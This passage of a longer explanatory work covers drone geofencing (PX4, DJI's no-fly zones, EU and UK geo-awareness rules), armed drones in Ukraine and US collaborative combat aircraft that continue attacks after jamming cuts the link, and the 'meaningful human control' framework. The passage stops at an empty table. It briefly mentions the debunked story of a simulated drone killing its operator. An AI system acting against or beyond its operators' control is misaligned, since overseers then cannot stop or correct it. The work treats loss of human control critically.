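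PX4 also rejects a mission whose route crosses the fence. This is better than stopping the drone in mid-flight, because the operator can redraw the route on the ground without draining the battery. These checks can't keep a drone inside the fence if its estimate of its own position is wrong, as it was on the test drone that flew through its boundary over Salisbury Plain.

### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules, the Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced GEO, a system of geofences it drew for its customers. DJI describes it as a voluntary safety feature meant to keep pilots from unintentionally entering restricted airspace around places such as airports, government buildings and prisons.

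Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's system compared the drone's GPS position with a stored map. If the drone was in or near a restricted area, the app warned the pilot, and the drone would not enter the area. A drone had crashed into the stands at that year's US Open tennis tournament, and DJI was working with the airspace data company AirMap to add the FAA's temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. In December 2015 DJI began a "mandatory" update in the United States and Europe. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* reports that by the time DJI dropped the blocks, the system also covered power plants and temporary restrictions around wildfires.

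A pilot with a good reason to fly in a no-fly zone could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review. In the United States, the FAA's automated system, LAANC, can immediately approve flights in controlled airspace near airports, but a pilot with that approval could still need DJI's licence before the drone would take off.

DJI later criticised this process, saying that the wait caused missed opportunities and was especially hard on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work, for whom delays were "simply unacceptable". DJI was answering criticism of its decision to drop the blocks, so it had a reason to stress the old system's faults. Delays are plausible, because a manual review takes longer than an instant FAA approval, but DJI gave no cases or waiting times, and its statement does not show how often delays held up emergency flights or whether anyone came to harm.

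DJI's map also caused problems because its airport zones were based on an international template that did not always match the FAA's airspace. A pilot could therefore be blocked where the FAA required no permission, or face no block where it did.

DJI replaced the blocks with warnings in stages.

| Date | Where the change took effect |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France |
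| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The remaining EU countries |
| 13 January 2025 | The United States |

In the United States, the no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", drawn from FAA data. The app alerts the pilot but no longer stops the flight. The pilot still needs the FAA's authorisation. The change reached each drone only when its operator accepted the update in the app.

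GEO blocked drones from entering a zone until DJI had issued a licence, which is hard to reconcile with the company's current claim that GEO was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That description fits the system's aim better than its effect on pilots, and it fits the warnings that replaced the blocks.

### Careless pilots and lawful missions

Blocks help most with pilots who don't know the rules, and there are many of them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) reports that only 21 per cent of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting. A warning can help these pilots too, but only if they notice it and act on it, whereas a block works whether or not the pilot is paying attention. In Williams's simulator, even qualified pilots who were busy with a camera sometimes missed alerts.

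Critics of the US change could point to a collision between a water-dropping aircraft and a small DJI drone during the Los Angeles wildfires, shortly before the change took effect. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* cites the collision and calls it surprising that DJI had made unlawful flights easier. The collision shows how much damage a careless flight near a fire could do, but DJI's US no-fly zones were still in force at the time and failed to prevent it.

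The argument against blocks is strongest at the same fires. A fire brigade may need a drone with an infrared camera where the authorities have closed the airspace to everyone else. The block applies to fire crews and sightseers alike, so somebody has to grant the crew an exception. Under the old system, a private company with no legal responsibility for the airspace made that decision, even when the regulator had already approved the flight. An hour's delay may matter to a crew looking for a missing person, while a hobbyist who wants to film a runway can wait a day without harm.

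A block also does little against a determined offender, who can use a drone without one. Its main benefit is preventing mistakes, and DJI could have kept that benefit with less disruption to lawful users by opening the zones automatically to anyone with official permission.

DJI said in January 2025 that there was "no evidence of increased risk" from the change in Europe. It published no supporting figures, and the European warnings had been in place for a year at most. Serious incidents are also so rare that a substantial increase is hard to detect. If a country normally has 20 confirmed drone incursions a year, it will have 25 or more in about one year in six by chance alone, so a real rise of a quarter could go unnoticed over a single year.

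The staged introduction allows a better test. Researchers could compare incursions in Germany and France during the first half of 2024 with those in countries where the blocks still applied, then check whether any difference disappeared after those countries switched to warnings. They would need to know which drones were DJI's and which had the update, but pilots' reports of drones near runways seldom include either. Until such a study is done, the case for warnings depends on the delays that blocks cause to lawful flights, not on DJI's safety claim.

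### European and British rules in 2026

The European Union and the United Kingdom require certain new drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace, a function called geo-awareness, but neither requires a drone to block a flight into it. EU law defines geo-awareness as a function that uses data from member states to detect a potential breach of airspace limits and alert the pilot, who then has to act (EUR-Lex, 2025).

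| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that need geo-awareness in 2026 | C1, C2 and C3 | UK1, UK2 and UK3 |
| Required response near a restricted area | Warning to the pilot | Warning to the pilot |
| Automatic block | Optional | Not required, but a long-term aim |
| Privately built drones | Exempt | Exempt |

These classes are for drones in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no individual authorisation. C1 drones weigh up to 900 grams and C2 drones up to 4 kilograms, while C3 drones can be heavier. The C1 wording set out by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, requires the drone to have "a warning alert to the remote pilot" and a way to load updated airspace data. According to EASA's guidance, EU countries have had to publish that data in a common digital format since January 2022.

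A European standard published in March 2026, EN 4709-003, gives manufacturers one way to show they meet the requirement. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, the manufacturer chooses how early the warning comes but must include a safety margin. Testers fly the drone at full speed towards the boundary, both head-on and at a shallow angle, and repeat each test three times. They normally allow the pilot at least three seconds to react. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time and, if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, another 22.5 metres before it stops. The warning must therefore come at least 68 metres from the boundary, plus any allowance for position error.

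The standard sets no reliability requirement for the function, although the drone must warn the pilot when the function is degraded or not working. It also assumes that the map needs no updates during a flight, so a drone that is already airborne when the authorities close the airspace over a new fire may not warn the pilot.

Drones can also apply height limits incorrectly. Some zones have limits measured from the ground below the drone, but a drone that cannot measure this may use its height above the take-off point. If it takes off from a hilltop, climbs 50 metres and flies over a valley floor 80 metres below the hilltop, its software registers 50 metres when it is 130 metres above the ground. The pilot remains responsible for staying within the limit.

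Manufacturers may add a geofence that automatically turns the drone away. The standard requires the geofence to work smoothly with the flight controls, and the drone must still give the warning. However, the standard does not provide a way for the drone to recognise official permission. According to iTeh Standards, no automatic system for managing authorisations is in place or standardised. A manufacturer that added such a geofence today would therefore have to decide whom to let through, as DJI once did.

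British rules began as a copy of the EU's and have started to diverge. UK product standards took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CAA. The *Explanatory Note* to the 2025 regulations that set them says that a drone's geo-awareness function must accept data on "relevant restricted areas", a broader category than the zones set specifically for drones. From 2028, the requirement will extend to UK0 drones, the lightest class, if they weigh at least 100 grams and have a camera.

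Many drones flown in Britain will have no such function for years. The rule exempts older drones without a class mark, and owners can keep flying most of these indefinitely. Drones with EU class labels also remain acceptable until 31 December 2027, as DroneDJ (2026) reports.

The CAA wants to go further. It expects geofencing to benefit national security and to help against negligent and deliberate intrusions, but says its approach is still developing as the technology matures. In its consultation, 56.4 per cent of those who gave a view supported mandatory geofencing and 33.9 per cent opposed it. Support for warnings was almost the same, at 57.5 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of what the pilots affected by a block think, because 77 per cent of the online responses came from people who fly model aircraft, which the geo-awareness rule does not cover.

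Opponents said the maps would need constant maintenance and that a rule stricter than the EU's might discourage manufacturers from selling in Britain. The first objection also applies to maps used only for warnings, but an out-of-date map does more harm when it is used to block flights. A pilot can check a false warning against an official source and fly on, but checking doesn't help if the drone won't start.

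The United States relies more on identifying pilots than on stopping them. DJI points out that more than a decade after GEO appeared, US regulators had not required geofencing and had chosen Remote ID, LAANC and pilot education instead. Remote ID can help police find someone who has flown over a fire, but by then the drone has already interfered with firefighting.

### Who can change a restriction

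Operators have more control over a particular flight than over the rules. On a PX4 or ArduPilot drone, the operator can usually end an automatic return by changing the flight mode, if there is a link to the drone. Under DJI's old system, an operator in a no-fly zone could only ask the company for permission to fly.

Owners of open-source autopilots can set the return height, the waiting times and the geofence. An employer can set these for its pilots, who may then face a restriction it chose for a different site. The autopilot's developers set the defaults, which many owners never change.

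A manufacturer with closed software can change its drones' flight restrictions across a whole country at once. DJI used updates to add restrictions in 2015 and to turn blocks into warnings in 2025. No law required either change, and DJI could in principle restore the blocks with another update. Operators who plan missions around such a drone depend on a policy that the manufacturer can revise.

States decide which airspace is closed and which functions a new drone must have. In Europe, a change to the official zone data alters the warnings on every compliant drone that loads the data, whoever made the drone. If Britain makes geofencing compulsory, the state will also decide where onboard software stops drones from flying, and lawful operators will need a quick way to get exceptions from the state.

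Governments also control which drones people can buy. According to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, the US communications regulator stopped authorising new foreign-made drone models after 21 December 2025, except those the Department of Defense approves. Models already authorised, including DJI's, can still be sold and used. An American fire department can therefore keep flying its DJI drones, and DJI still sets their built-in flight restrictions.

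## Armed drones that continue without a data link

A civil drone that loses its data link usually lands or flies home, because finishing the job is rarely worth the risk. In a war, the enemy often cuts the link on purpose. If armed drones always turned back, a jammer could stop their attacks, so some now continue the mission on their own, at least for the last part of the flight.

### How jamming moves decisions to the aircraft

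A jammer sends radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the noise 100 times more strongly than the commands. Jammers often stand near whatever they protect, and hills and buildings block more of the operator's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail shortly before an attack, when the operator most needs it. Jamming can also block satellite navigation signals, leaving the drone unable to find its way home.

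Last-stage guidance is software that uses a camera to steer a drone towards a target the operator has already selected, so the software can work without a data link. What the operator loses is easier to see when an attack is divided into choosing the target, approving the attack, following the target and, if something changes, stopping the attack.

| | Choosing | Approving | Following | Stopping |
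|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown drone with a link | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Hand-flown drone after losing its link | Operator, beforehand | Operator, beforehand | Nobody | Nobody, but the drone will probably miss |
| Last-stage guidance with a link | Operator | Operator | Software | Operator |
| Last-stage guidance after losing the link | Operator, beforehand | Operator, beforehand | Software | Nobody |
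| Weapon that searches for a type of target | Software, within limits that people set | Whoever launches it, for a type of target | Software | Operator, if there is a working link |

Last-stage guidance is meant to take over only the task of following the target. But once the link fails, the operator also loses the ability to stop the attack. A hand-flown drone that loses its link will probably miss, which gives some protection to a civilian who has just walked up to the target, though the drone may hit somebody else. A drone with last-stage guidance is likely to hit the selected target even if the operator no longer wants it to.

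Programmers can set rules for when a drone breaks off an attack, such as when its camera loses the target. These rules cover only changes that the software can detect.

### Success rates reported from Ukraine

Most of the recent evidence on how well this works comes from the war in Ukraine. Many of the drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from a camera in the nose. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington research institute CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent by removing the need for constant manual control and a stable link.

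CSIS interviewed dozens of people, including Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but its list of findings does not attribute the percentages to any of them. The figures may therefore come from manufacturers, who have a product to sell. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is correct only if the earlier rate was at the top of its range. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent, the middle of each range, would be fivefold.

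CSIS also reports that, with autonomous navigation, one or two drones are often enough for a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. If each drone has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, a unit needs five to ten drones on average for one hit, and at 70 to 80 per cent it needs fewer than 1.5. The two sets of figures roughly agree, but they may come from the same people.

Neither comes from a controlled comparison. Units may save their more expensive guided drones for clear weather or easier targets, and jamming varies from week to week and place to place. A fair test would send both kinds of drone against similar targets on the same part of the front and record every launch, including the failures. "Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point on the target. Still, the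 reported difference is so large that these biases probably don't explain all of it.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with guidance software, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Such software has since become much more common. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates its large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. It reports that the software can steer a drone precisely to its target after the operator loses contact, and that it has largely solved the problem of jamming. The newsletter's account is better evidence of the software's spread than of its success against jamming, which would have to be judged from hit rates under jamming.

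By summer 2026 Ukraine was using guided drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres to attack supply lines in Russian-held territory, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The drones cost thousands of dollars each and steer themselves to their targets semi-autonomously. RSIS cites analysts who counted 130 strikes by these drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. The count indicates large-scale use, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches.

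Russia is developing similar weapons. In May 2025, the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, announced its mass production. They say it can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). If so, a person would still choose and approve the target, but the only evidence for how the Tyuvik works is its developers' description.

Many unmanned systems in the war still depend on human operators throughout their missions. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, operators steered all of the machines remotely. Defense One (2026) reports that people still fully control some machines, such as supply robots and medical evacuation vehicles, while AI products handle at least some functions on a growing number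 of others.

CSIS found that Ukrainian operators kept the decision to attack and could override the drones' autonomous functions. But Ukraine adopted autonomous guidance largely because jamming blocks operators' commands, and the override is least dependable under jamming.

### Recognition errors and cheap hardware

Hit rates do not measure how often drones hit the wrong thing, and there is much less public evidence on wrong identifications than on hits. CSIS reports that recognition software can lock on to a target from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. However, software that recognises a vehicle from further away may still confuse it with another.

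The software may misidentify an object, for example by labelling a civilian lorry as military, or it may lose the right object and follow a similar one nearby. An operator who selects the target on a clear picture can prevent the misidentification, but nobody can correct a switch to another object once the link has failed.

The danger of misidentification depends on where the drone is searching. Suppose software correctly labels 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly labels 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. On a road where 5 of every 100 vehicles are military, it would flag about five military vehicles and five civilian ones, so half of its "military" labels would be wrong. At the front line, if 95 of every 100 vehicles were military, only about 1 in 360 of the same software's "military" labels would be wrong. A person who checks each label can catch many of these errors, so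 removing that person is far more dangerous on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front than in a trench system that civilians have left.

CSIS lists countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye among the benefits of recognition software, but it also names camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the problems that have slowed wider use. Both may be true, since a program can learn to recognize targets under one kind of netting and fail with another. CSIS says the models need constant new data from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing its methods. Sensors also malfunction in harsh weather.

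Cheap hardware adds to these problems. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of pictures to suit small, inexpensive processors. This lets them retrain a model quickly when the enemy changes its equipment, but the training includes fewer examples of everything else, including the tractors, ambulances and buses that the model must distinguish from military vehicles. A low-cost camera makes these distinctions even harder at long range.

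People also make these mistakes, especially when they are tired, under fire or watching a broken-up video feed. CSIS lists relief from fatigue and stress among the software's advantages. Researchers would need to show the software and a tired operator the same pictures, including some of civilian vehicles, to find out whether the software makes fewer errors.

Guidance also changes what operators need to learn. CSIS reports that training on drones with autonomous features can take as little as 30 minutes and at most a day, whereas soldiers once needed extensive flight hours. Half an hour may be enough to learn how to select a target and start the guidance, but it leaves little time to learn when the tracking is likely to fail.

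### Loitering munitions and nominal approval

A loitering munition is an expendable unmanned aircraft that can circle over an area, detect a target and dive into it. Militaries have had them since the 1980s, long before the current guided FPV drones. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) used only open sources to catalogue the automated functions of 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. They also included case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

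Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as keeping a person in charge. The operator must authorise a strike on a target the system has designated, watches the flight over a two-way link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts therefore do not class most of them as autonomous weapons. The exception they discuss most is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks air defences and can strike without human intervention once activated. They say it is unclear whether any military has used such weapons in an autonomous mode.

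ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an American advocacy group, groups Harpy-class munitions with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems, all of which can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. A Phalanx gun stays on its ship and fires at missiles and aircraft that come close, so the crew know where it will shoot, whereas a loitering munition may fly a long way before it finds a target. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by a Dutch peace organisation, warns that with more mobile weapons the user may not always know exactly where and when an attack will happen.

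Bode and Watts conclude that automation appears to have already reduced the quality of operators' control over particular attacks, and may make it "more nominal than meaningful". For example, if the software labels a vehicle on a blurred picture and gives the operator a few seconds to respond, the operator can approve the strike but may have no way to check the label. Collision-avoidance displays that preselect a manoeuvre for the pilot carry a similar risk.

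The study is better evidence of how designers have divided the work than of what operators do in combat. Advertising describes what a weapon is supposed to do, and armies rarely publish how long an operator looked at the screen or how often anyone called off a strike. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of data limits what anyone can know about the quality of control, and they ask states to release more, including details of operators' training. The catalogue also predates the spread of cheap guidance. In 2023 they found references to AI for only two of the 24 models, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

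### Collaborative combat aircraft in late 2026

The US Air Force's unmanned jets, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), are far more capable than these drones and are supposed to return from their missions. Stassis (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that the Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

A pilot tells such an aircraft what to do, and its software does most of the flying. In a test announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older unmanned jet, to manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol and carry out simulated engagements, according to *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" to a YFQ-44A for the first time, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*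 (Stassis, 2026). The onboard software interpreted each order and worked out how to fly it, according to an Air Force statement reported in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026). The pilot commanded one aircraft, and the combat tasks were simulated.

Software has since taken on coordination between aircraft, deciding where each one flies as pilots would in crewed fighters. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

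Weapons come under a stricter rule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons," and only a human operator may decide to release one. In the July 2026 test, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account, quoted by TWZ, the software took in data on the target's track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft then fired.

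A general quoted in the Air Force's announcement said the test showed that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could be compatible with the rule if the parameters are narrow enough. A pilot who permits an attack on one identified aircraft within the next 30 seconds has made nearly the whole decision. If the pilot could permit attacks on any aircraft in a large area for an hour, the software would be choosing the target. The announcement does not specify how much a pilot may delegate.

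Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that General Atomics' YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. These tests show that an order passed through the software can launch a missile. Because the tests used digital targets in secluded airspace, they could not show how well a pilot and the software together would tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly or civilian one.

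The programme's one reported crash, on 6 April 2026, involved basic flight software. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (its balance point). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot. If a computer has the wrong balance point, it can move the control surfaces too much or too little, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. The calculation also has to stay correct when the aircraft drops a missile weighing about 160 kilograms.

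Flights resumed about six weeks later with revised software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force official quoted by Breaking Defense, said the response to the crash "validates our approach" of accepting risk in testing instead of in service. Finding such a fault over a desert is better than finding it in combat, but fixing one fault quickly does not show how many remain. Helfrich also favours putting unfinished aircraft into operators' hands early. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, he argues that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" is better than a perfect one that never arrives. Operational airmen, not engineers or test pilots, controlled every YFQ-44A flight in the exercise that release describes. They are more likely to encounter surprises like those Triton operators reported, though someone must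 record them for the findings to be useful.

The widely repeated story of a simulation in which a drone killed its operator is not evidence about any of these aircraft. An Air Force colonel was reported in 2023 to have described the simulation, but the Air Force said that it had run no such simulation and that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment", according to Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

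### When the situation changes after approval

In its July announcement, the Air Force said that a human operator keeps command of a CCA "at all times", but did not explain what the aircraft does when its link fails. The case for letting it continue is that jamming shouldn't be able to cancel a decision a commander has already made. Supporters can add that an artillery shell cannot be recalled after it is fired. Army Recognition, a trade publication, argues that a CCA loses its value for the mission if it needs perfect communications and a clean GPS signal.

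But the commander approved the attack based on how the situation looked at the time. An ambulance may since have stopped beside the target, or the crew may have abandoned their vehicle and raised their hands. SIPRI (2020), produced by the Stockholm peace research institute with the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until surrendering. When no soldiers are nearby, somebody has to be watching the video for a surrender to be noticed.

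The strength of the reply depends mainly on how much time passes between the operator's approval and the weapon's arrival. Suppose that an event that should stop an attack happens near a given target at random, once an hour on average. The table gives the chance that such an event happens between approval and arrival for a drone flying at 25 metres per second.

| Point of approval | Time to impact | Chance of a relevant change |
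|---|---|---|
| 300 metres away | 12 seconds | 0.3% |
| 1 kilometre away | 40 seconds | 1.1% |
| 180 kilometres away, before launch | 2 hours | 86% |

The once-an-hour rate is invented, and on a busy road it could be far higher. The comparison still shows that a drone continuing without a link for its last few seconds is very different from one carrying out an order given before launch. Better recognition software that lets a drone lock on from a kilometre away instead of 300 metres helps it get past a jammer, but also more than triples the time in which the operator may be unable to stop it.

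The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because a guided drone follows its target, while a shell falls near the place its crew aimed at. In 40 seconds, a lorry driving at 50 km/h covers more than half a kilometre and may end up outside a school that the operator never saw.

A commander's intent usually also includes conditions. For example, a commander may want a lorry destroyed on an empty road but not beside a bus. Without a data link, the drone's software may keep following the lorry and attack it even if a bus is now next to it. The software can apply the commander's condition only if its camera and training allow it to recognise a bus.

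A drone that always broke off its attack when the link failed would protect people near the target, but the enemy could defeat any attack with a jammer. A better compromise is a short time limit that lets the drone finish an attack the operator approved seconds earlier, on an object the operator had picked out, and otherwise makes it break off. Bode and Watts recommend limits on how long and over what area such weapons may operate. The time limit should be shorter where civilians are present, and the drone needs a reasonably safe way to abort, since a one-way drone still has to come down somewhere with its explosives. A CCA, the most expensive of these aircraft, can turn round and land with its missile still on board, so the argument for letting it continue without a link is weaker.

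## Meaningful human control as a standard for design

When a weapon loses its link, the operator who chose its target can no longer affect the attack. Whether that operator still controls the weapon depends on what counts as control. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have debated this question since 2013 under the name "meaningful human control", and engineers have begun to turn the idea into requirements that also suit civil aircraft.

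### Origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The principle is that people, not computers, should keep control of decisions to use lethal force and therefore stay morally responsible for them.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to autonomous weapons that led to the principle of meaningful human control. Machines may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. Some people think it is wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however capable it is. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

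Many states and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control, but it gave engineers little to work from. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may not control the part of the process that matters, or may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Naming that person as responsible isn't enough either. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court may be unable to convict an operator who lacked them, and convicting them would be unfair.

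### Tracking: the system responds to people's reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street, know that helping is right and still be unable to go outside. The phobia stops their behaviour from responding to a reason they accept, so blaming them would be unfair.

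With a drone, the process runs through the operator, the ground control station, the data link and the onboard software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat all of these as one decision-making system. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tests a belief by asking what the person would believe if the facts were different. In simplified form, if R is a reason for the system to do X, tracking requires that

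- if R held, the system would do X, and
- if R did not hold, the system would not do X.

The system has to pass this test in a reasonable range of situations, so one good result proves little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave correct answers because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A drone's recognition software could likewise learn to identify military lorries by the mud around them, and perform well until it mistook a farmer's vehicle on the same track for a military lorry.

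Tracking requires a system to respond to both the facts of a situation and the operator's reasons. If children were near a target, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour because the operator has a reason not to harm them. A system with a camera that detects children would still fail this requirement if its software had no rule for breaking off the attack.

The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic law even when its owner interprets that law unusually. Tracking doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a commander may knowingly use an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon then does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly to blame.

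Designers can also improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The same reasoning supports keeping a drone away from places where its failsafe is dangerous.

### Tracing: someone understands the system and can answer for it

A drunk driver may be unable to control a car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because the driver chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that many people design and use. Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who

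- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders may accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Together, they have the necessary knowledge and sense of duty, but no individual has both, so a responsibility gap remains.

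Tracing is also meant to prevent accidents. Before a flight, a pilot who will rely on automatic collision avoidance should check that the system will let them do what the job requires. The pilot can't check everything and has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If an accident happens because the designers didn't do this, responsibility may pass to them from the pilot.

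The checking could be very demanding for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians may be present, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. Ordering a general to take responsibility doesn't give them the time or knowledge to assess all this.

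### Control by design and control by intervention

People can control a system by deciding beforehand how it will behave or by stepping in while it runs. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find both approaches in US policy. Control by design depends on testing, legal review and training, which give people grounds to trust the system. Control by intervention, which they call "finger on the button", lets an operator override the system if it goes wrong. Watchkeeper had both kinds of control, since its ground computer checked each route for terrain and its crew had a key for aborting a landing.

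Firlej and Taeihagh compare two hypothetical weapons to show how hard it is to judge an override. People set the limits for both weapons, and each weapon then picks its own targets within them. Nobody can override Weapon A, while an operator can veto Weapon B's attacks, but only within a very short time. That operator is "on the loop" but may be no more able to prevent a mistake than if the veto did not exist. The policy Firlej and Taeihagh studied allowed for overrides but gave operators no specific guidance on when to use them.

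Control by design has a different weakness in that it is limited by what the designers know. Testers can't try every input, and software that keeps learning may behave differently after the test. Firlej and Taeihagh cite US military studies that found existing test methods inadequate for such software. In cases of urgent military need, a senior official could also waive both the testing and override requirements, leaving only the legal review. The waiver could therefore remove much of the control by design along with the operator's ability to intervene.

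In their study of US rules for automated cars, Firlej and Taeihagh found that Illinois and Connecticut required a driver who was ready to take over but did not specify which tasks the driver had to perform. Florida required no human driver in the car. California allowed cars without a driver on board but required a remote operator and a two-way link, an arrangement similar to that of an unmanned aircraft.

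### From philosophy to engineering requirements

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to put in a specification. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that designers can work towards. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also fit unmanned aircraft.

The first is an explicit domain of use, covering where the system can work and where it ought to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list geofencing and flight envelope protection as ways to keep a system inside its domain, so they treat some limits on the operator as a means of human control. They add that moral boundaries are often blurred and that people should decide when to depart from them.

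The second property is that the people and the software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits. WK006's software status was "on ground" while the crew were waiting for the aircraft to land. The same kind of mismatch occurs when a Triton operator enters a height, then unknowingly replaces it by clicking on a waypoint.

The third property concerns what people can do and what others may blame them for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

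responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes information, skill, tools and time. WK042's crew had the pitch and engine readings they needed but no authority to use them to fly the aircraft, so under this rule they bear little responsibility for the loss. WK050's crew had the authority to cut the engine but did not know that the aircraft was climbing, so their authority exceeded their ability.

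The fourth property is a two-way link between the system's actions and people's decisions. People making a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. This requires records of design choices as well as flight data. For example, a flight log might record that an aircraft stopped its motors at 60 metres, but not who approved the filter that let it happen.

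Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and each is a matter of degree. They set no threshold, so a designer can use the properties to compare two versions of a drone but not to certify that either is under meaningful human control.

### Four cases

The table applies tracking and tracing to the Watchkeeper WK042, which flew on false airspeed readings; the SkyRanger, a bridge drone that climbed when it lost GPS; the two Amazon drones that stopped their propellers in mid-air; and a weapon that continues its attack after losing its link.

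| Case | Did the system respond to the relevant reasons? (tracking) | Did someone understand it and answer for it? (tracing) |
|---|---|---|
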